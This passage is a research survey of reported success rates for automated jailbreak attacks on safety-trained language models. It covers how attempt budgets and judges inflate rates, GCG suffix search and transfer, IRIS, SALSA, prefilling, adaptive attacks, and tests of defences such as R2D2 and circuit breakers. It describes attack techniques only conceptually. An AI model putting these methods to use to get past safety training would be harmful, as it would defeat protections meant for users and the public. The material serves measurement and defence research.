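# Reported Success Rates of Automated Jailbreak Attacks on Safety-Trained Language Models

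## What an attack success rate measures

After training a large language model on text, developers usually give it safety training, which teaches it to refuse requests for help with things like fraud, malware or weapons. A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Since 2023 researchers have built automated jailbreak attacks, programs that search for such inputs, and they usually report the results as an attack success rate (ASR). Published rates range from nearly zero to nearly 100%, sometimes for the same attack or the same model. Much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers count successes.

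Attacks also differ in the access they require. With white-box access, the attacker can read the model's weights and gradients, which in practice means having a copy of the model. With black-box access, the attacker sees only what the model's interface returns. An attacker without the target's weights can optimise an input on another, open model and then send it to the target. The success rate on the target is called a transfer rate.

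A static attack is one the attacker fixes in advance and does not change in response to the target. An adaptive attack is one the attacker designs for a particular model or defence, or adjusts in response to it. A low success rate from a static attack shows only that those particular inputs failed.

### The definition

Suppose a researcher has n harmful requests and allows the attack up to K responses for each. A judge (a person, a word list, a classifier or another language model) decides whether each response counts as a success. The ASR is the share of requests for which at least one response passes. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use this definition, which in simplified notation is

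ASR = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

where sᵢ is 1 if any of the responses to request i passes the judge, and 0 if none does.

The term "attack success rate" is slightly misleading. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the rate usually counts the goals an attacker reached, not the attempts that succeeded. An attack that fails 99 times on a request and then succeeds once gets the same credit as one that succeeds immediately. Some studies instead report the share of attempts that succeeded, and the two figures can be very different.

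### The attempt budget

A larger K raises the rate without any improvement in the attack. If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, then at least one of 90 attempts succeeds about 60% of the time, and at least one of 400 succeeds about 98% of the time.

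Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in a well-known comparison. In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported that their method, which varies the settings a model uses to generate text, succeeded on 89% of requests against Llama 2 13B, while GCG, a search for adversarial suffixes, succeeded on 31%. The 89% came from the best of 392 responses per request and the 31% from a single response. In a separate test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with output randomness set high, and got a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier evaluation had scored 88% on that model. The two judges were not identical, and the requests were fairly easy, since one plain attempt at each had scored 31% in the earlier evaluation. Even so, a new attack should clearly have to beat plain repetition.

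Real attempts rarely satisfy the formula's assumptions. Many attack programs rewrite a request based on the model's last reply, so each attempt depends on the ones before it. Attempts may also be near-copies of each other. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a case in which a hundred attempts per request used the same input on a model with its randomness switched off, so the attempts were almost identical. The paper recommends reporting how many responses were distinct.

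Requests also differ in difficulty, which affects the ASR even when attempts on each request are independent. Suppose that half the requests in a test succeed on 2% of attempts and the other half never succeed. The average chance per attempt is 1%, but after 90 attempts the ASR is about 42%, compared with about 60% if every request had a 1% chance. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a similar pattern in jailbreaking data for several leading models. The formula held for individual requests, but the average over requests generally rose more slowly because a small number of requests were extremely hard. They described the slower rise as a power law. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the rise follows a clean power law, though its model also relies on differences between requests.

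A success rate at one budget is therefore a poor guide to the rate at another. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on GPT-4.1-mini with 159 requests. Random changes to letters and capitals did worse than a trained suffix generator on the first attempt but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. They also estimated p for each request from 100 attempts and used the formula to predict the rate after 1,000. Across the attacks, models and judges they tried, the predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average. If an attack succeeds on a request once in 500 attempts, the first 100 will probably include no successes, and the formula will then predict that it never succeeds. Modelling how difficulty varied across requests cut the error to under two points.

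### The judge

The simplest judge checks each response against a list of refusal phrases and counts it as a success if it contains none of them. But a response can avoid every phrase on the list and still be useless. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic, for which its developers had reported 43% success against GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

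Their alternative, StrongREJECT, scores usefulness as well as non-refusal. A language model reads the request and the response, decides whether the response is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

so that a refusal scores zero and so does an empty answer. Against 1,361 responses with human labels, phrase matching overstated success by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while StrongREJECT was off by about 0.01. Part of the explanation is that jailbreaks tend to damage the answer. The methods that did most to stop safety-trained models refusing also lowered the quality of answers from Dolphin, a model without safety training, which had no refusals to overcome. This does not make jailbreaks harmless. An attacker who could choose the best of 37 methods for each request would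 have averaged at least 0.95 on all three safety-trained models in the study.

Early checks of language models as judges were more encouraging than later ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a test on 100 pairs of prompts and responses in which GPT-4 agreed with expert annotators 88% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 95% of the time. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared judges with human labels on 596 responses. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the real successes, but about one in six of the responses it flagged were not successes. Three general-purpose language models caught between 6% and 65% of the real successes.

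*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on the output of five attack methods and found that four automated judges did little better than chance. The labels covered only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This removes the easy refusals and makes the task much harder than usual, so the near-chance figure is not a judge's accuracy on all responses. It still bears on published rates, because a reported ASR counts flagged responses as successes. On some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and wrong, so agreement between them did not make a verdict reliable.

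Judge errors can also distort a comparison between models. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected rate, for one response per request, as

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge passes, and FPR is the share of failures that it passes by mistake. In their example two models each truly yield on half the requests, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because its mistakes fall differently, one model appears to yield 46% of the time and the other 60%.

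The more attempts an attack makes at a request, the more likely the judge is to pass a failed response by mistake. Nguyen and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a judge that wrongly passes 1% of failed responses. With 50 independent attempts per request, an attack that never worked would have a measured ASR of about 39.5%. The labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest that this happens in practice. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that tries a request up to 10,000 times with random changes to its characters, had the highest ASR before correction for false positives and the lowest after it.

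### Sampling error

Many jailbreak papers test 50 requests, often drawn from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. With so few requests, chance can considerably affect the measured success rate, even with a perfect judge. The textbook error bar for n requests uses the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n), which is zero when the observed rate p is 0% or 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that such error bars are too narrow in small tests and recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results.

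When an attack succeeds on all n requests, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is n / (n + 1.96²), which is about 93% for 50 out of 50. By symmetry, 0 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 7%. For 25 out of 50, the interval runs from 37% to 63%. These intervals treat the requests as a random sample of the requests that matter, and they leave out errors by the judge and variation between runs of the attack.

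### Eight attacks under three judges

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues examined these problems together in one experiment. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), using the same 50 AdvBench requests, and scored the results with three judges: refusal-phrase matching, a fine-tuned classifier, and Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT instructions. The table pools the three models, so each figure is based on 150 cases.

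| Attack | Phrase matching | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (an attacker model refines the request) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model itself | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rephrasing | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

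Translation into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, ranked first of the eight attacks under two judges and last under the third. The study had no human reference labels, so the disagreement alone does not show which judge is wrong. However, the researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, which strongly suggests that the two judges that ranked translation first overrated it. There is no similar evidence for DeepInception, where the classifier found no successes and Qwen3-30B found 56. Qwen3-30B's high score for the persuasive rephrasings also calls for caution, because the model helped write them.

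The ranking of attacks also depended on the budget. On Vicuna, with Qwen3-30B as judge, rewriting scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each, and DeepInception scored 32% with one response. When the researchers cut rewriting to a single search and gave DeepInception five responses, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The Wilson intervals do not overlap in either comparison, so the choice of 50 requests cannot alone explain the gaps. But the change altered the structure of the search as well as the number of responses, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

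Their last experiment used no attack. When Llama 2 answered each of the 50 unmodified requests once, no judge counted any answer as compliant. The researchers then collected 100 answers to each request, at the default randomness setting of Ollama, a common program for running open models. The ASR was now 100% by phrase matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3-30B. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. One of the researchers read the answers informally and estimated the true figure at roughly 42%. If that is even approximately right, a single refusal was weak evidence of how the model would respond to a persistent user.

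### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together enough to make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. The first is conceptual coherence, which requires the underlying quantities to be of the same kind. Comparing a best-of-392 rate with a one-response rate fails this condition, as would comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. The second is measurement validity, which requires each rate to accurately measure its underlying quantity. Using the same judge for both rates is not enough, because its error rates may differ between models or attacks.

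The validity of a success rate also depends on which requests are tested. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests and found that some, such as a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work, did not violate the providers' rules under any reasonable reading. In the category for political activities, they judged that compliance would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one request in ten. The evaluation that introduced the set had reported success rates above 80% in that category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

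## Success and transfer rates of optimised suffixes

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced both GCG and AdvBench. Many later success rates come from tests that use GCG, AdvBench's requests or both. GCG needs white-box access to the model it runs its search on.

### How GCG finds a suffix

GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and searches for a suffix, typically 20 tokens long, that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing to help. If r is the request, s the suffix and y the desired opening, the search tries to minimise the loss

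L(s) = −log P(y | r, s)

where P(y | r, s) is the probability that the model produces exactly y after reading r and s. Raising that probability from one in a million to one half lowers the loss from 13.8 to 0.7.

Because a suffix consists of separate tokens, the search cannot adjust it by tiny amounts. GCG uses the gradient of the loss to estimate which token changes would lower the loss most and shortlists them for each position. It then measures the true loss for a random selection of those changes, keeps the best one and repeats. With the usual settings of 500 steps and 512 candidates per step, one suffix takes about 256,000 evaluations of the model, even if the published rate counts a single response per request. The search adds up the losses for several requests to find a universal suffix, and also for several models to improve transfer.

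The search targets only the opening of the reply because a harmful request has many possible answers, and a suffix meant for many requests cannot target one specific answer. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a model that has begun by agreeing will probably go on to answer. But because the loss measures only the opening, it can be low when the rest of the reply is useless, or high when a harmful answer opens in other words. A suffix might also get the model to agree by changing the subject, so the researchers made the target opening restate the request. A low loss still did not guarantee a good attack. In one run, success on other models rose while the loss was falling quickly, then dropped as the loss levelled off, a possible sign of overfitting to the source models.

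AdvBench contains 500 harmful instructions, which an uncensored language model wrote from the researchers' examples. Many of them are similar, and Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) point out in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* that 25 contain the word "bomb". This similarity probably makes it easier for a suffix to succeed on held-out AdvBench requests than on unfamiliar ones, and it is why many later studies use a more varied subset of 50.

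### White-box rates

Zou and colleagues first used GCG to optimise a separate suffix for each of 100 requests. It succeeded on 99% of them against Vicuna-7B and 56% against Llama-2-7B-Chat. They then optimised one universal suffix per model on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others, where it succeeded on 98% for Vicuna and 84% for Llama 2. AutoPrompt, the earlier search method on which they based GCG, also reached 98% on Vicuna in the universal test, but only 35% on Llama 2.

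On Llama 2, suffixes made for a single request did much worse than suffixes made for 25 different requests, which is odd because a tailored suffix should work on its own request at least as often. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, found the same pattern on five models. (This is a different Huang from the one whose 2023 method varied a model's generation settings.) They made one suffix for each of 50 AdvBench requests and tried every suffix on all 50. On Llama 2, 34% of the suffixes worked on their own request, while the best single suffix worked on 88% of the requests. On Llama 3, the two rates were 2% and 18%.

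Part of the reason is luck. When Huang and colleagues restarted GCG with ten random seeds, the resulting suffixes varied considerably in how many requests they worked on. The search also produced better suffixes when it started from some requests than from others. More surprisingly, suffixes did better on average across all the requests than on the ones they were optimised for, which suggests that the loss is a poor predictor of success. The 88% is somewhat inflated, since the researchers chose the best suffix and scored it on the same requests. Still, GCG evidently often stops far from the best suffix, so a low success rate may reflect a weak search as much as a robust model.

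### GCG on Llama 2 in later studies

Later studies have reported much lower GCG success rates on Llama 2 than the original 56%. One of them, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), introduced PAIR and compared it with GCG. The table gives white-box rates for GCG, and the figure for Chao and colleagues is from the July 2024 version of their paper.

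| Study | Requests | Judge | Rate on Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 100 from AdvBench | Reasonable attempt to comply | 56% |
| Chao and colleagues | 100 from JailbreakBench | Llama Guard | 2% |
| Huang and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | Llama Guard 2 | 34% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | Phrase matching | 34% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | Fine-tuned classifier | 4% |
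| Nguyen and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | Qwen3-30B | 18% |

JailbreakBench is another public set of harmful requests, and the Llama Guard models are safety classifiers from Meta. The original paper defined success as the model making a reasonable attempt at the task, and said that deciding this might take human judgement. Later papers, however, attribute a phrase-matching rule to the original paper.

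Other settings differed too. Zou et al. and Chao et al. ran the search for 500 steps, and Nguyen et al. ran it for 250. Nguyen et al. left randomness on in the model's output, whereas Chao et al. and Huang et al. turned it off. Chao et al. used the models' default system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, where these existed. Nguyen et al. state that they did not set out to reproduce the original scores.

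Chance can explain only some of the spread. The 95% Wilson intervals for 56 successes in 100 (46% to 65%) and 17 in 50 (22% to 48%) just overlap, but the interval for 2 in 100 ends at 7%. Llama Guard is a strict judge, and it missed 47% of the responses that human experts counted as successes in a check by Chao and colleagues. Even if it missed half the successes on Llama 2, though, the corrected rate would be only about 4%. The requests, the system prompt and the quality of the search remain possible causes, but no study in the table varied them one at a time. The judge's effect is clearest in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, where the same attack on the same 50 requests scored from 4% to 34% depending on the judge.

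### Transfer to commercial models in 2023

For the transfer test, Zou and colleagues optimised three universal suffixes, two on two sizes of Vicuna and the third on Vicuna and another open model, Guanaco. They made a fourth by joining the three end to end. The table shows success rates on 388 requests not used in the search. "Any suffix" is the share of requests for which at least one of the four worked.

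| Target | No suffix | One suffix (Vicuna and Guanaco) | Joined suffix | Any suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 24.2% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 38.4% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 14.4% | 66.0% |

Later papers tend to quote the last column, where the attacker had more attempts per request. The GPT and Claude models gave one response to each suffix, so an attacker had up to four attempts per request. Google's PaLM-2 gave eight responses to each suffix, for up to 32 attempts.

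The paper also reports its GPT results inconsistently. Its results table gives the figures shown here, 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4, but its overview of the experiments gives 87.9% and 53.6%, and its introduction gives "up to 84%" for the two models together. The two GPT-4 figures differ by nearly seven percentage points, and someone citing the paper could use either.

Zou and colleagues suggested that the suffixes worked better on GPT models than on Claude because of Vicuna, which its developers trained on ChatGPT's replies, making it a rough copy of GPT-3.5. In image recognition, attacks transfer especially well between a model and its copies. They said the real test would be whether attack success improved with similar copies of Claude and GPT-4. In one such experiment, suffixes optimised on Llama models trained on Claude's replies had the highest transfer rate of the settings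 they compared. But that rate is an average over several target models, so it doesn't show whether success rose on Claude in particular, as their explanation predicts.

Other evidence for this explanation is mixed. The four suffixes together did about as well on Claude 1 as on GPT-4, so the divide is not simply between two companies. Claude's chat interface also seemed to filter some inputs before they reached the model, although its programming interface did not. Chao and colleagues later tested GCG suffixes that had worked on Vicuna against newer versions of the commercial models, and 57% worked on GPT-3.5, 4% on GPT-4 and none on two Claude models. These results fit the idea that GPT-3.5 was unusually exposed, but the developers may have patched their models by then, because Zou and colleagues had warned them before publication. The explanation is reasonable for GPT-3.5 but has much less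 support for Claude 2's 2.1% success rate.

### The dispute over universality

Meade and colleagues tested on 13 open models whether optimised suffixes are "universal", meaning that they work across models as well as across requests. They optimised three suffixes on each of the source combinations from the 2023 paper and measured how much each one raised the success rate over the plain request. Transfer was inconsistent. The average gain was zero on Llama2-7B-Chat and on one model each from the Gemma and Starling families. Optimising directly on a robust model did not always help either. Three suffixes made for Llama2-13B-Chat raised its rate by an average of only four points, and suffixes did not transfer reliably between the 7B and 13B versions.

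The robust models had all been through preference training, in which a model learns from judgements about which of two replies is better. Models that had only learned to imitate example replies were much easier to attack, even when they seemed safe. For example, one that Meade and colleagues trained on Llama 2's replies gave harmful answers to just 0.2% of plain requests, averaged over five test sets. GCG found working suffixes faster for these models, and most of those suffixes also worked on new requests from other test sets. Meade and colleagues therefore dispute that suffixes are universal across models, though they found considerable universality across requests.

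Meade and colleagues say that their results do not contradict the original ones. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They claim that GCG does not reliably find transferable suffixes, not that such suffixes are impossible. The two papers also summarise their runs differently. Meade and colleagues averaged over three suffixes, while the highest 2023 rates counted a success by any of four.

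Huang and colleagues' results help reconcile the two positions by showing that the same attack can look weak when judged by a typical suffix and strong when judged by the best of a batch. Fewer than 10% of their single-request suffixes worked broadly across requests and models, but those few worked very well. Choosing the best of 50 raised the highest transfer rate from 50% to 94% on Vicuna and from 22% to 82% on one Mistral model, while transfer to Llama 2 and Llama 3 stayed fairly low.

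### What predicts transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for what distinguishes the suffixes that transfer. They made 10,000 suffixes on each of four open models, 100 for each of 100 requests, and tried each suffix on the other 99 requests. Their main measurement relies on an earlier finding that a model's internal activity shifts in a characteristic direction when it reads a harmful request. Adding this "refusal direction" to the activity makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often.

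The best predictor of success was how far a suffix pushed the model's activations away from the refusal direction. With the other measurements at their average values, a push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and about 37 on Llama 2. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation on every model. Some requests were also easier than others to jailbreak with any suffix.

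Suffixes optimised on Llama 3.2 transferred to Qwen, a less robust model, far more often than Qwen's suffixes transferred to Llama 3.2. How strongly a suffix pushed the model away from refusal predicted whether it would transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, but there were too few successes in the other direction to tell.

These are correlations, so Ball and colleagues also changed the GCG loss to reward a larger push. On Llama 3.2, the best setting raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% across 40,000 combinations of request and suffix. That is a relative increase of about 50%, but a modest gain for the strongest predictor in the study. Measuring the push requires white-box access, so only the developers of GPT and Claude can check whether it also explains the rates on those models.

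### IRIS and SALSA

Huang and colleagues had already built the refusal direction into an attack. Their method, IRIS, adds a penalty to the loss when the refusal direction is active in the source model. It also replaces the stock opening with the reply that the model gives when the researchers suppress that direction. They optimised the suffixes on Llama 3 alone and then sent them to commercial models, with these results on 50 held-out AdvBench requests:

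| Target | Best single suffix | Any of 50 suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 86% |
| o1-preview | 48% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 66% | 78% |

The widely quoted rates come from the first column, where each request got one suffix and one response. Most studies with rates this high allow many more attempts per request. However, the researchers had picked that suffix from 50 by its results on other requests. They define the best suffix for each pair of source and target models, which implies trying all 50 on the target first, but their estimate of 50 responses per target is too low to include those trials. If the selection did use the target, the attack required more than one response per request overall.

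The rates also depend on a hand-written jailbreak, because they come from combining IRIS with AutoDAN, a genetic search that starts from one. AutoDAN alone scored 56% on GPT-4o, and adding IRIS raised the rate to 76%. GCG, which doesn't need a hand-written jailbreak, scored 2% alone and 22% with IRIS. IRIS therefore added 20 points in both cases, or ten requests out of 50. On HarmBench, a different set of 200 requests with a different judge, the combination of IRIS and AutoDAN scored 56% on GPT-4o with one suffix.

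In *SALSA* (November 2026), Rajput and colleagues trained a small generator on 1,686 successful GCG suffixes from three open models. It produces new suffixes almost instantly, without a fresh search for each request. In the main tests, they tried 100 suffixes per request rather than selecting among them, and counted a request as a success if any suffix worked. The success rate on 100 AdvBench requests was 99% for GPT-3.5 and 45% for GPT-4o.

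The paper describes the GPT-4o result as more than double that of its strongest baseline at the same budget, AmpleGCG-Plus, an earlier suffix generator that scored 22%. IRIS was not among the baselines. SALSA's lead over AmpleGCG-Plus is too large to be sampling error, but it may be weak evidence about the generators themselves. AmpleGCG-Plus scored only 1% when its training suffixes came from Llama 2 alone, and 22% when they also came from Vicuna and Guanaco. SALSA's suffixes came from a third mix of models, and Rajput and colleagues credit that mix for the lead.

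The effect of the budget is easiest to see on Llama 2 13B, where the paper reports SALSA's success rate for different numbers of suffixes:

| Suffixes per request | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 15 | 48% |
| 25 | 73% |
| 50 | 84% |
| 100 | 96% |

If every suffix had an independent 5% chance of success on every request, the expected success rate would be 54% after 15 suffixes and 72% after 25, close to the observed rates. The expected rate after 50 would be 92%, which is too high, presumably because some requests are harder than others. The individual suffixes are therefore weak, and most of the attack's success comes from trying many of them. The paper compares SALSA with other attacks but not with 100 repetitions of the plain request, which would show how much the suffixes add.

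SALSA scored 45% on GPT-4o, lower than the 76% for IRIS, even though SALSA was allowed 100 times as many suffixes per request. The IRIS figure benefits from a hand-written starting prompt, and the studies used different requests and judges, so the gap does not show that GPT-4o became more robust between them. The closest comparison to SALSA is IRIS combined with GCG, which scored 22% with one suffix. Huang and colleagues did not report a result for 100 suffixes.

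## Adaptive attacks and the rates reported for defences

Researchers usually run attacks such as GCG and PAIR the same way against every model. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) instead looked for each model's weaknesses and chose a combination of techniques to match. They reported a 100% success rate on nearly every model they attacked, including several on which earlier attacks had mostly failed.

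### What tailoring added

Andriushchenko and colleagues used 50 AdvBench requests. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. They tailored the attack to each model but not to each request, although any automated search still ran separately for each request.

The attacks combine a few techniques. A written template surrounds the request with instructions that make the model less likely to refuse. A random search then makes small changes to a suffix and keeps those that make an agreeing reply more likely. Unlike GCG, this search needs no gradients. It needs only the probabilities the model assigns to its next token, which some commercial interfaces provide. A suffix that worked on an easy request can also be the starting point for a harder one. Some of the attacks also use a feature of the model's interface.

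The table shows how the success rate rose on three open models as the researchers added ingredients.

| Model | Template | With random search | With search and reused suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |

On GPT-4o, the standard template scored 0%, and adding random search barely helped. A template rewritten for GPT-4o scored 72% without search, and 100% with search and reused suffixes. The rise from 0% to 72% is better evidence that tailoring an attack to a model makes it more successful than the rise on Llama 2, where each request also got thousands of extra attempts.

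The search could take up to 10,000 steps per restart with up to 10 restarts, or 100,000 steps per request, though one restart was usually enough. On Llama-2-7B, the new attack reached 100% with one restart, while persuasive rephrasing had scored 46% with one and 92% with ten. This comparison is less impressive than it looks, because a single restart of the random search can involve thousands of queries and so is not equivalent to a restart of persuasive rephrasing. The step count also leaves out the trial and error that went into the templates, such as refining the standard one rule by rule on GPT-3.5.

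Anthropic did not reveal token probabilities for its Claude models, so the researchers could not run the search on them directly. They first tried suffixes found on GPT-4, and these scored 100% on Claude 3 Sonnet and 0% on Claude 3 Opus. They then used prefilling, an interface feature that lets the user write the opening of the model's reply. Combined with the template, prefilling scored 100% on Opus without any search. An evaluation limited to transferred suffixes would have made Opus look far more robust than Sonnet.

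The 100% for Claude 2.1 is the least reliable of these results. The researchers inspected the responses from every model and found a significant number of false positives, failed responses that GPT-4 had judged successful, only on Claude 2.1. The attack on this model also took up to 100 restarts, compared with up to 10 for Claude 2.0. On Claude, a restart means drawing another response, so each one is another chance for the judge to pass a failure by mistake. Three other judges also gave nearly perfect rates in almost all cases, but the researchers caution that a response with the top score may not be of real use to an attacker.

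### Access routes that have closed

Some interface features that these and earlier attacks used are no longer available. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended that developers use prefilling to enforce output formats or keep a character consistent. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Opus 4.6, launched in February 2026, does not support prefilling. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject requests that change the output randomness settings, so the 2023 attack that varied those settings cannot be run on them. By April 2026 Anthropic had retired all the Claude models in the 2024 study from its interface, although researchers can still request access to Claude 3 Opus.

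Earlier attacks relied on a setting in OpenAI's interface that let users shift the probabilities of chosen tokens. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that OpenAI stopped these attacks before their study by changing the setting so that it no longer affected the probabilities the interface returned. Their own search needed only the 20 highest token probabilities, which OpenAI had made available in December 2023.

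These changes make the 2024 rates a poor guide to what an attacker can do through a current interface, but they do not show that the models themselves have become more robust. Anyone with a copy of an open model can still prefill its replies, whatever the commercial providers allow.

### R2D2

In adversarial training, developers run an attack on a model during training and teach it to refuse the resulting inputs. *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced the request set of the same name, used this approach to make R2D2, a version of the open model Mistral 7B trained against GCG. The paper reported state-of-the-art robustness against that attack.

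GCG succeeded on only 6% of requests against R2D2, while in the same evaluation PAIR scored 48% and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) scored 61%. Like PAIR, TAP has an attacker model rewrite the request in response to the target's replies, but it tries several lines of rewriting and drops the weak ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues later reached 100% with a tailored attack, but they used different requests and a different judge, so the 61% and 100% figures are not directly comparable. In their own tests, however, the standard template with search and reused suffixes scored only 12%, while a template with a different structure scored 90% on its own and 100% with search.

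Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tested R2D2 again, alongside an ordinary safety-trained Mistral and a Mistral with their own defence. (Andy Zou also led the GCG paper.) These are some of the success rates on HarmBench requests:

| Attack | Ordinary Mistral | R2D2 | Mistral with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
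| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Inputs transferred from TAP | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |

R2D2 complied with harmful requests less often with a GCG suffix than without one, apparently because it had learned during training to treat the suffix as a reason to refuse. PAIR and TAP produce ordinary prose, which lacks this cue, and PAIR's success rate was only about ten percentage points lower on R2D2 than on ordinary Mistral. The two models' training also differed in other ways, so this gap does not exactly measure the effect of adversarial training.

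A low success rate for the attack a defence was built to stop is weak evidence that the defence will stop other attacks. Training can lower that rate by teaching the model to recognise one kind of input, and the model may still give the harmful answer when the request takes another form.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers are meant to avoid this problem. The training pushes the model's internal activity while producing harmful text away from its original pattern, so that a harmful answer breaks down partway through, but leaves its activity on harmless text roughly unchanged. Zou, Phan and colleagues describe the method as independent of the attack because it targets harmful output rather than a type of input. They did not train against GCG, so their low GCG rate is better evidence of robustness to unfamiliar attacks than R2D2's. On Llama 3 8B, the GCG success rate fell from 44.5% to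 2.5%, and the average over nine attacks and the plain requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%.

Huang and colleagues reported that IRIS, a later attack on the refusal direction, had a 25% success rate against circuit breakers, ten times the rate for GCG. An attack that is new to a defence can therefore still be too weak to test it properly.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, strengthened one of the attacks from the original evaluation. The attack alters embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model, so the attacker needs white-box access and the input need not correspond to any real text. The original version succeeded 9.6% of the time on Llama 3 with circuit breakers and 15.7% on Mistral. A different optimiser and starting point raised these rates to 51.7% and 57.2%. Checking 20 responses per request during the search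 then raised both to 100%. On Llama 3, these extra attempts accounted for slightly more than half of the total increase.

The same attack also scored 100% on Llama 2, Vicuna and an earlier Mistral model, none of which had circuit breakers. The attack shows that the original evaluation was too optimistic, but it can't be used to measure how much protection circuit breakers add, because every model fails it. Schwinn and Geisler call this kind of attack unrealistically strong for testing proprietary models. They consider it mainly relevant to open models and useful elsewhere as a sanity check.

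### Twelve defences before and after adaptation

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported the broadest test of this kind in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work. These included a gradient search based on GCG, an attacker model that learned from its results through reinforcement learning, and a language model that repeatedly rewrote the most promising attempts. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

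The main reported result is a success rate above 90% against most of the 12 defences, but only two of the tests involved jailbreaks. In those two, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 100% of the time against circuit breakers and 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised protective prompt. The other ten tests involved prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user.

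Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, in which models use software tools to carry out office and travel tasks. The table compares AgentDojo's standard fixed attack with the researchers' rewriting search for some of the defences. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, PromptGuard and PIGuard are classifiers that try to detect injected instructions, and MELON runs the model twice and compares its actions.

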